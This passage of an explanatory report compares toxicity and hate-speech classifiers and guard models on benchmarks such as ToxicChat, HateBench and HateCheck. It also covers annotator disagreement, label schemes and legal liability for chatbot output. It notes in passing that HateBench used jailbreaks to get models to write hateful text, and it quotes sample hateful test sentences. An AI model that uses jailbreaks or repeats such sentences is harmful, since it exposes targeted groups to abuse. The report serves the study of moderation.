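| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| *Encoder trained on:* | | | |
| Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
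| ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| ToxicChat's own prompts | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Perspective missed more than 97% of the toxic prompts, and its true miss rate may be higher. The researchers did not read prompts that Perspective gave extremely low scores, so any toxic prompts among them were not counted as misses. The other classifiers' precision may also be overstated, because it excludes any false alarms they would have raised on the unread prompts.

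The threshold explains part of Perspective's result. In the first round of labelling, a threshold of 0.04 cleared 4,668 of 7,599 prompts and left 2,931 for people to read. If those 2,931 contained 98% of the toxic prompts, as in the trial, then roughly 18% of them were toxic, and about a third of all acceptable prompts were false alarms. That is far too many for a filter that works without human review, but Perspective's scores still contained useful information. An operator who saw only the 2.7% recall might have discarded a classifier that could have cut the number of prompts people had to read by more than half.

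Another part of the difference comes from how the researchers labeled prompts. They marked a prompt as toxic if it tried to make the chatbot write toxic text, even if it was worded politely. Perspective's definition of toxicity does not cover a polite request for cruel jokes.

The encoder results are the better evidence that training data matters, because the model and the test stayed the same. Training on prompts from ToxicChat raised F1 from 28.4% to 72.1%, although some of the older datasets were ten times larger. ConvAbuse, which contains abuse people directed at conversational systems, was the best of the older datasets. Training on all six together did worse than training on ConvAbuse alone, although ConvAbuse's result varied widely between training runs.

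Lin and colleagues also expected the chatbot's reply to help identify a toxic prompt, for example by being a refusal. But adding the reply to the prompt raised F1 only from 72.1% to 72.6%, and the reply alone gave 63.3%. Vicuna was an early model and may have complied with many requests that a current chatbot would refuse, so replies could be more informative today.

Guards have since scored higher on ToxicChat, but published F1 scores for the same guard can differ by a factor of two. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guard, both tested guards that Lek and colleagues had tested.

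| Guard | Lek and colleagues | *Exstill* | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 69.0% | 83.1% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 64.4% | 77.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0% | – | 30% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2% | 50.9% | 26% |

*Exstill* reports each guard's result in its best mode. For Qwen3Guard, this probably means choosing whether "controversial" prompts count as unsafe. Lek and colleagues' own results fit that explanation, because the 4B model's average precision across all thresholds was 90.5%. The model ranked the prompts well, but its threshold was poorly suited to this dataset. The low scores in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* are harder to explain, but they could come from a different selection of prompts or a different way of reading the guards' answers. A developer who wants to compare a new guard with an old one should therefore rerun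 the old one instead of copying its score.

### HateBench: hate speech written by models

ToxicChat tests classifiers on text that people wrote. The main early study of text that models wrote is *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models for text about 34 identity groups, using three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones. They sent each prompt three times unchanged and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which produced 11,016 replies. At least two of the researchers labelled each reply, and a third settled disagreements. After removing 3,178 refusals, they had 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful.

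They ran eight hate speech detectors on these texts and on posts people had written on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The scores below average the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | All model-written texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
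| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

All eight detectors did better overall on the model-written texts than on people's posts. Shen and colleagues also scored each detector on each model's texts separately, and the same was true in 46 of the 48 combinations. The exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT, an older model from Meta.

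These results do not show that model-written hate speech is easier to detect in general, because the model and human texts differed in other ways, any of which could alone explain the gap. The models answered six short prompts, so their texts are probably more alike than posts by thousands of people. More than 90% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models, which tend to write blatant hate speech. The human posts also came from another dataset, with its own labellers and rules. The researchers also removed refusals, one of the main sources of false alarms in a chatbot, so the scores do not account for them.

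Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in performance on GPT-4's text partly to its being more varied and less readable, and partly to swearing. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some used a swear word to stress how amazing a group was. Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53.7% of GPT-4's.

The researchers conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, but the drop has more to do with detectors that treat swearing as hate speech than with newer models. GPT-4 does not normally swear when it describes a group of people, and it probably did so because of the jailbreaks. Becker and colleagues also noticed that jailbroken models swore in texts that were not hateful. TweetHate's score hardly fell between the two models, so GPT-4's text was not hard for every detector.

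When Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026, the detectors again did worse on people's posts than on model-written texts overall. Perspective scored 0.484 on the human posts, down from 0.679 in the original study, though the dataset was the same. Shen and colleagues had not published their thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose the ones that gave the highest F1. They appear to have used the model-written texts to do this, which would put the detectors at a disadvantage on the human posts.

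The repeat study also generated new texts with the six original models and three others. GPT-4, which had written 321 hateful texts for Shen and colleagues, now wrote none because the two jailbreaks no longer worked. Becker and colleagues say that detectors still perform significantly worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, their new texts from those models contained no hate speech, so they could measure only false alarms. They had GPT-5-mini label the texts, and its labels agreed with a human check 88% of the time. OpenAI's detector did best on this new dataset, perhaps because OpenAI also made the labeller.

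### Do detectors trained on comments fail on text written by models?

HateBench gives little support to the claim that user-generated and model-generated text differ, and ToxicChat does not test it, because people wrote all of its prompts. ToxicChat's results show that classifiers trained on comments fail on requests to chatbots. People wrote both kinds of text, which differ in purpose and labelling.

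*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, reports that several classifiers struggled to separate toxic from non-toxic text in ToxiGen, a machine-written collection, and that people found its texts close to human writing. But ToxiGen was designed to contain hard cases, using a toxicity classifier to steer the model toward subtle hate speech without obvious insults as it wrote. HateBench's jailbreaks mostly produced easier cases. Deliberate rewording also lowers detection, whether a person or a model wrote the original.

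Classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar human writing. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied fans of otome games, which are romance stories aimed mainly at women. A language model given an explanation of the task and five examples did much better on the fans' posts than Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and a Chinese classifier.

Most likely, a classifier fails when the texts or the rules differ from those it learned, and authorship only roughly predicts when this will happen. A fairer test would have people and models respond to the same requests, give all the responses to the same labellers without saying who wrote them, and use one threshold throughout. Until somebody runs this test, an operator will learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own texts than from knowing that a classifier was trained on comments.

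### Who is legally responsible

Most toxic text is legal in the United States. Calling a council planner a moron is an opinion, and neither the writer nor the website that shows it is likely to lose a lawsuit over it. The law matters more when the text makes a false accusation or a threat.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to Mondaq, a Massachusetts court applied a test requiring that the company provide an online service, that the claim treat it as the publisher or speaker of the text, and that the text come from somebody else. If a forum member falsely accuses a planner of taking bribes, the planner can sue the member but not the forum. A separate part of Section 230 protects websites that remove posts in good faith, so the forum can run a filter without becoming responsible for everything the filter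 misses.

Section 230's protection for hosts has limits. The Massachusetts court ruled that it did not protect Meta from claims that Instagram's design harms children, and let those claims proceed. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *California v. Meta* that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it immunity. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that websites will now have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can get the cases dismissed. Cope works for EFF, which has long defended Section 230.

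If a chatbot invents the accusation about bribes, it is hard to name anybody else who provided it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the chatbot is the speaker. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published a similar argument and added that the rule on good-faith removal assumes a company is moderating somebody else's text. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing, saying that AI-generated polemics go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". A remark at a hearing has no legal force, but it shows that at least one justice doubted that the protection would apply.

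The law firm Crowell argues that Section 230 can cover generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court compared a recommendation algorithm to a neutral channel for what users post. But the Court decided that case under an anti-terrorism law and did not interpret Section 230. The comparison is also weak for most chatbot replies, because the algorithm passed on posts that people had already written. The argument is stronger when a chatbot translates an accusation that someone else made.

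Two March 2026 rulings involving Meta, compared on Eric Goldman's blog (2026), suggest when courts may apply Section 230. In *Bouck*, the court refused to apply it because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements at issue. In *Suddeth*, the court applied it because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread content. The *Bouck* court later dismissed that case under federal securities law.

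Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the *Bouck* ruling does not bind other courts and came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that the allegations were true. But the ruling is consistent with Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), which describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230's protection at this stage in cases about generative AI.

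The reasoning in *Bouck* could also affect filters on user-generated text. A forum contributes some of the words when it has a language model rewrite a comment instead of deleting it. Courts have generally allowed websites to make small edits that do not add to whatever makes a text unlawful, so changing "moron" to "person" should be safe. The forum would have a much weaker defence if the model turned a vague complaint into a specific false accusation. Suggesting the new wording to the author, and publishing it only if the author agrees, would probably reduce the risk.

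In the European Union, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content that a user supplied, as long as the host does not know about it or removes it quickly after finding out. A sufficiently precise report from a user can count as knowledge, so ignoring reports is riskier than in the United States. Article 7 allows hosts to look for illegal content voluntarily without losing this protection, which makes it safer to run a filter. Many EU countries also prohibit some hate speech that is legal in the United States, so the question of who is responsible for hateful text comes up more often there.

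Article 6 covers information that a user provides. A chatbot's reply does not fit this description well because the company's own system generates it, although the user's prompt shapes the result. The duty to explain removals also applies to what users provide, so a company that discards its chatbot's draft does not have to explain why under that rule. The roles of host and generator can overlap. X hosted Grok's posts, but the company that owned X also ran the model that wrote them, so it would be hard to argue that they came from an outside user.

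Companies may also try to pass responsibility to the people who write the prompts. In July 2026, xAI sued a man, alleging that he used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. This is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI was also defending several lawsuits, including one in London, about whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. Winning against the user would not settle those cases, because a court could hold both the user and the company responsible.

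## Binary labels: toxic or not toxic

The simplest labels for a filter are "toxic" and "not toxic". Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, which checks chatbots' replies, uses these two. It scores either the whole reply or each sentence, and by default flags anything that scores above 0.5. The developer gets a yes-or-no answer, but the classifier learned from the judgements of many people, who often disagreed.

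### From five votes to one label

Suppose five annotators read two comments about a cycle lane. All five call "Whoever approved this is a moron" toxic, but only three say the same of "Did anybody at the council even look at a map?" A majority vote labels both comments toxic, though the second would have been labelled not toxic if one of those three had voted differently.

| Votes for "toxic" | Majority label | Share of votes |
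|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Toxic | 1.0 |
| 3 of 5 | Toxic | 0.6 |
| 2 of 5 | Not toxic | 0.4 |
| 0 of 5 | Not toxic | 0.0 |

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its scores are from their targets. For a comment with target v and score s, the usual loss is:

loss = −[v × ln(s) + (1 − v) × ln(1 − s)]

If the target for the map comment is its majority label, v is 1, and the loss is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.51 for a score of 0.6. If the target is the share of votes, v is 0.6, and the same scores have losses of 1.23 and 0.67. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the classifier to be almost certain about a comment that two in five people found acceptable. A classifier trained on shares can learn to score the map comment near 0.6 and the moron comment near 1, so a forum with a threshold of 0.75 would remove only the moron comment.

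Some training software accepts only one label per example. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that training on one annotator's vote, picked at random in each round, gives the same loss on average as training on the share of annotators who chose each label. In their experiments on images, picking votes at random worked as well as training on shares when they used all the votes, and somewhat better when they used only five or ten per image.

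Majority labels keep some of the information in the votes, because a classifier learns from many similar comments. If 60% of all readers would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five would label it toxic 68% of the time. If 80% would, the panel would label it toxic 94% of the time. With enough examples, a classifier trained on majority labels would score the second kind of comment higher, although it would overestimate how many people object. With few examples, it depends more on individual labels, and a different panel would reverse a toxic label on the first kind of comment about a third of the time.

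### What classifiers gain from vote shares

Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on vote shares made their Wikipedia classifier slightly better at ranking comments. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared training on vote shares with training on single labels, using tasks that involved images, politeness and whether one sentence follows from another. Training on shares gave equal or better accuracy and brought the models' probabilities 32% closer to the annotators' votes. The models were also more likely to be uncertain about examples on which annotators disagreed.

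Results for abusive language are less encouraging. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A model trained on majority labels was 80% accurate on posts where all three agreed and 58% accurate on the rest. Training on the share of votes each label received left both figures almost unchanged. On posts that divided people between hate speech and offensive, however, it lowered the model's average confidence in its mistakes from 71% to 65%. A third model, with a separate output for each annotator, was 50% confident in such mistakes, but it was less accurate on contested posts.

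No model could score very highly on the contested posts, because their majority labels are unreliable. If two thirds of all people would choose one of two labels, a majority of a new panel of three would choose that label only 74% of the time.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied sexism in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment. Training a classifier on the vote shares instead of the majority label brought its predictions closer to the votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The classifier also didn't reliably identify which comments were contested, so a platform could not depend on it to choose what moderators should read.

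The same study found that models with fairly similar F1 scores made opposite errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender, including religious advice on modest dress. Smaller models trained on the labelled comments missed sexism that was only implied.

### How much people disagree about toxicity

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment received five ratings, and all five matched for only 15% of comments. The figure would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because the researchers chose many from the score ranges where people had disagreed most in a pilot study.

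In the survey, about half of the comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher, meaning at least 90% likely to be toxic, had a median rating of at least "moderately toxic". A median of "slightly toxic" counted as disagreement with Perspective. The paper gives the share as 50%, 51% and 45% in different places. This is the survey's best-known result, but it is known incorrectly as the share of participants who agreed with Perspective.

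This result could occur even if people never disagreed about what is toxic. If Perspective's scores are calibrated for data in which half of all texts are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 has a 50% probability of being toxic on a site where 10% of comments are. The low agreement may therefore be due as much to the base rate as to differences of opinion.

The survey's other findings are better evidence that people differ in what they consider toxic. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. The odds were 22% lower for people who had seen toxic content online. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the group a comment discusses give more nuanced ratings than randomly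 chosen raters.

Some disagreement is error. Pachinger and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 of Jigsaw's comments and found that five votes per comment help to separate mistakes from real differences. In HateXplain, annotators also marked the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. These annotators had apparently noticed the same things but judged them differently.

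Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people choose their own thresholds. When they used Perspective's scores to predict which comments a participant would not want to see, accuracy was 37% with one threshold for everybody and averaged 68% with personal thresholds. But the shared threshold was a poor baseline. Its 35% precision and low accuracy together imply that it flagged nearly every comment, whereas hiding nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers also appear to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same few ratings, which would make the results look better than they are.

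### Rude "and" or rude "or"

Annotators may also disagree because a definition is unclear or because their instructions differ from it. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its labelling instructions required only one of the two. The choice of version changes the label for only the middle two of these four invented comments.

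| Comment | Rude? | Likely to drive people away? | Public definition | Labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get lost, you moron." | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |
| "You lucky bastard, congratulations!" | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "Perhaps this forum isn't for people like you." | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "The cycle lane opens in May." | No | No | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The public definition and the labeling instructions can produce very different labels. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 60 are rude, 50 are likely to drive people away, and 30 are both. The public definition of toxic covers only the 30 comments that are both, but the instructions cover all 80 that are either. A classifier that followed the instructions perfectly would have a precision of 38% by the public definition, and retraining it on more labels of the same kind would not help.

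The second condition is also hard to judge from a single comment, because it depends on who else is in the discussion. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context. People may not think about the second condition unless someone mentions it. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked people how they decide whether a comment is toxic. The answers fell into five main themes, such as insults and threats, and none was about people leaving.

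### The argument for two labels

The argument that two labels are enough has three premises:

1. A filter must either show a text or withhold it.
2. A yes-or-no decision needs only a yes-or-no label.
3. One definition of toxicity serves every setting, so the same label can be used everywhere.

Most platforms can do more than keep or remove a comment. They can also warn the author, demote the comment or send it to a moderator. Having these extra options isn't a serious problem for two-label training, because the classifier still produces a score, and a platform can set a different threshold for each action.

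A score does not measure how serious a text is, however. All five annotators might call "moron" toxic, while only two notice the threat in "I know which school your children go to." If moderators read comments in order of score, they would read the insult first. To put the threat first, the platform needs a separate label for threats or a measure of severity.

The second premise fails when someone needs to know why a comment was labelled toxic. If the forum tells the author of the moron comment only that it was "toxic", the author can't tell whether the problem was the insult or the criticism of the council, so they can't write a useful appeal. The forum could still use two labels for the first check and have a moderator or a language model add a reason to the comments it removes, which takes less work than labelling every comment in detail.

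The third premise is the weakest, because communities have different rules. Changing the threshold makes a filter stricter or more lenient but doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks texts. Kumar and colleagues report that Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though no rater found it toxic. It gave 0.48 to a message in capitals that called Republican politicians clowns, which raters considered fairly toxic. A forum that allows friendly swearing but forbids political insults would need a threshold above 0.83 to allow the first comment and below 0.48 to block the second. A guard model with a written policy could follow the forum's rule and still give a yes-or-no answer, so the problem is the shared definition rather than the binary label.

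All three premises are more plausible for a chatbot's replies. The application can release a draft or generate another, a rejected draft requires no appeal process, and one company sets the rules. Two labels may therefore be enough for a tool like Protect AI's scanner, if the developer agrees with the scanner's definition of toxicity.

Two labels are also more practical because toxic comments are rare, and dividing them into categories leaves few examples of each. Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample of Wikipedia comments contained about 340 attacks. Five equally common categories would have had fewer than 70 examples each, and in practice there would probably have been far fewer threats than insults.

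People also agree more easily on whether a comment is toxic than on why. In Kumar and colleagues' data, all five raters chose exactly the same categories for only 0.4% of the comments they all considered toxic. This is a strict test, because raters could choose several categories for each comment. Annotators disagreed on about half of the posts in HateXplain's test set, but for 43% of those posts they disagreed only on whether the post was hate speech or offensive language. Counting both as toxic would reduce the share of all posts with disagreement to under 30%. This wouldn't help a filter meant only for hate speech, which has to separate the two.

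Two labels also make it easier to compare classifiers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) note that researchers can merge more detailed labels into two and still use *HateCheck*, their set of tests for hate speech classifiers. The results are less comparable, though, when the labels have different definitions.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend asking annotators to rate harm on a scale, for example from 1 to 5, and predict that this would reduce disagreement. The 2021 survey used a five-point scale and still found a great deal of disagreement. But a scale records degrees of harm that yes-or-no votes leave out, so a developer can later convert the ratings into two labels at any cutoff.

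### What HateCheck found

One accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. Röttger and colleagues therefore wrote 29 groups of test sentences, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen groups contain different kinds of hate speech, and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it. The harmless sentences include counterspeech, which challenges hate and often has to quote it, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection.

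The table shows accuracy on nine of the groups. The researchers tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. The figures for Llama-3, an open language model from Meta, come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech. The paper's list of Llama-3's most common errors does not include the first two groups.

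| Kind of text | Example | Correct label | Perspective | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate immigrants." | Hateful | 99% | – |
| Implied contempt | "Immigrants belong in a zoo." | Hateful | 85% | – |
| Harmless swearing | "Shit, I forgot my keys." | Not hateful | 98% | 94% |
| Insult to one person | "You make me sick." | Not hateful | 85% | 38% |
| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants." | Not hateful | 54% | 85% |
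| Reclaimed slur | A slur used with pride | Not hateful | 28% | 29% |
| Counterspeech that mentions hate | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." | Not hateful | 18% | 20% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | Not hateful | 16% | 6% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | Not hateful | 4% | 63% |

Perspective labelled 77% of the 3,728 sentences correctly, and labelling everything hateful would have scored 69%. It handled insults without slurs fairly well, but it usually mislabelled sentences that contained hateful words but rejected them. A filter with this weakness would remove many replies that defend the people under attack.

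Binary labels group together sentences that don't belong together, and a more accurate classifier would not change that. For example, a hate speech filter has to give "You make me sick" the same label as "I love immigrants", because neither is hate speech. A toxicity filter has to give it the same label as "I hate immigrants", because both are toxic.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples.

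### Newer models on the same cases

Current models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four Chinese language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95% and 97%, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 counterspeech sentences that quote hate, although its output sometimes identified them as quotations. Some of the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, because HateCheck has been public for years.

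All four models mislabeled the same 26 sentences. In 24 of these, the target was not a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such sentences "not hateful", but the models labeled them hateful. The models had no label for "abusive, but not hateful". A toxicity filter should still flag most of these sentences.

Other errors depended on which group a sentence named. HateCheck contains 325 hateful sentences that are identical except for which of seven groups they name. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups on average, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap did not shrink significantly.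 Hy4 also began to miss more hatred of immigrants, because the definition does not list them. An operator who used these models to explain removals could therefore give two people contradictory reasons for the same sentence.

A high score on HateCheck does not show that a model can handle contested posts. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and they dropped sentences if fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

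Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested models on 300 real posts that contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The models agreed little with the majority of annotators, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were older than Wang and Song's. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur, though its makers designed it to judge conversations with chatbots, not posts.

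Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break the policy. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the rise to lower scores for all posts, not to the model getting better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. But the average score fell more for reclaimed uses (by 0.13) than for derogatory ones (by 0.06), so the instruction may have helped a little.

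For these labels, the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to. The same words could be an attack if they came from someone outside the group, and a filter given only the post's text usually can't identify who wrote it.

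## Coarse multi-class labels and what they cover

When a classifier has several labels, a forum can use them to explain why it removed a comment and to treat threats more strictly than insults. The benefit depends on how the labels relate to each other and how many of the forum's rules they cover.

### Four ways to arrange labels

The comment "Shut up, you moron, or I'll come round and shut you up" is both an insult and a threat. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, which can be any number, and then turns these scores into probabilities.

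If only one label may apply, the classifier uses a function called softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all the labels

If several labels may apply, the classifier puts each raw score through its own sigmoid function and ignores the other labels:

probability of a label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−its raw score))

The same invented raw scores give very different results.

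| Label | Raw score | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Threat | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Identity attack | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With softmax, the threat gets a low probability only because the insult is more obvious. A forum that sends probable threats to a moderator would miss this one. Softmax suits labels that exclude each other, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues use softmax for that choice in GLiGuard, and separate sigmoids for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

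Forcing a single label onto each text can also distort training data. For ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues had three language models sort texts into 13 kinds of harm or "unharmful", and kept a text only if at least two models assigned it the same category. If one model labelled a text as violence, another as harassment and the third as hate speech, the researchers discarded it, although all three had classified it as harmful. The rule removed 4.8% of the generated texts about finance, medicine and law. ExpGuard was therefore not trained on these texts, some of which were probably harmful in several ways at once.

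Nested labels form a tree, as in OLID, a collection of 14,100 tweets that Zampieri and colleagues published in 2019. Its annotators decided whether a tweet was offensive, then whether an offensive tweet had a target, and then whether the target was an individual, a group or something else. The probabilities multiply along each branch. If a tweet is 90% likely to be offensive, 80% likely to have a target if it is offensive, and 70% likely to target an individual if it has a target, then the full label is about 50% likely to be right. A filter can still act on the first label alone.

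Severity levels are ordered, but a softmax classifier doesn't use that order. The training loss is no larger when it mistakes a severe text for a safe one than when it mistakes it for a moderately severe one. A developer can instead give each cut-off its own sigmoid. Suppose the sigmoids give a text a probability of 0.9 of being at least low severity, 0.6 of being at least medium and 0.1 of being high. The probability that it is exactly medium is then 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5.

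### Seven schemes in use

| Scheme | Labels | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | Hate speech, offensive language, neither | One of three |
| OLID | Offensive or not; targeted or not; individual, group or other | Nested |
| Jigsaw's 2018 competition | Toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | Independent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 categories in six families: harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content, violence | Independent, with narrower categories inside broader ones |
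| Llama Guard 4 | 14 hazards, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate and election misinformation | Safe or unsafe, then every hazard that applies |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Severity for each: safe, low, medium or high |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe, controversial, unsafe | One of three, plus a kind of harm |

Perspective's main labels closely follow Jigsaw's six, with "profanity" instead of "obscene" and "identity attack" instead of "identity hate". Llama Guard and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard generate their verdicts as text. They apply softmax to all possible next words, so raising the score of "safe" lowers the probability of "unsafe", and vice versa.

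Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks texts that some policies allow and others forbid, though it looks like a middle level of severity. An operator still has to decide what to do with these texts. Azure's "medium", by contrast, is meant as a degree of harm. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) adapted Microsoft's four levels to grade toxic images and used their order to design weaker and stronger attacks on models.

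### One decision from many scores

A filter that can only show or hide a text has to combine its category scores into one. The simplest rule is to take the highest. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) does this with OpenAI's 13 scores, so a reply counts as safe only if it scores low in every category.

The rule adds up false alarms. If each of n categories wrongly flags a share f of acceptable texts, and the categories make their mistakes independently, then:

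overall false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If thirteen categories each independently flag 0.5% of acceptable texts, the share flagged by at least one is 1 − 0.995^13, or 6.3%. To keep that share at 0.5%, each category could flag only about 0.04% of acceptable texts.

In practice, the categories overlap. "Harassment/threatening" is a narrower version of "harassment", and one model produces all the scores in a single pass over the text. A harmless review of a crime novel may score high for violence, graphic violence and threats together. If each of the thirteen categories flags 0.5% of acceptable texts, the overall rate could range from 0.5%, if they all flag the same texts, to 6.5%, if they never flag the same one. An operator can measure the actual rate by checking what share of its own acceptable texts are flagged in at least one category.

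The highest label score can also underestimate the probability that a text is toxic. Suppose a text has calibrated probabilities of 0.40 for harassment, 0.35 for hate and 0.30 for a threat. A filter that requires one score to reach 0.5 leaves it up. If the three labels were independent, the probability that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70, or 73%. This mistake is easier to avoid with softmax, because the classes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities can be added. Suppose a tweet scores 0.35 for hate speech, 0.25 for offensive language and 0.40 for neither. The top label is "neither", but a toxicity filter should add the first two scores, which gives a 60% probability that the tweet is toxic.

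GLiGuard uses fixed rules instead. It classifies a text as unsafe if its safe-or-unsafe output is "unsafe" or if it assigns the text any harm label. It normally assigns a label only if the score is at least 0.5, but when no label reaches 0.5, it assigns the one with the highest score. A text that scored 0.35 for "benign" and 0.40 for "hate" would therefore count as unsafe. Zaratiana and colleagues point out that such rules can't reduce recall. The rules can reduce precision, though, and the researchers left the jailbreak-strategy rule out of their main results because average F1 was best without it.

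A developer can also train a separate output for the overall verdict. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* describes a small guard from Musubi that does this for a fixed list of 23 hazards, and advises operators to rely on the overall output because the categories vary in reliability. If operators type in their own categories instead, the guard bases its overall verdict on the highest category score. Scores in this mode run low, so the default threshold is 0.115, because a threshold of 0.5 would miss too much.

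### How many of a forum's rules the labels reach

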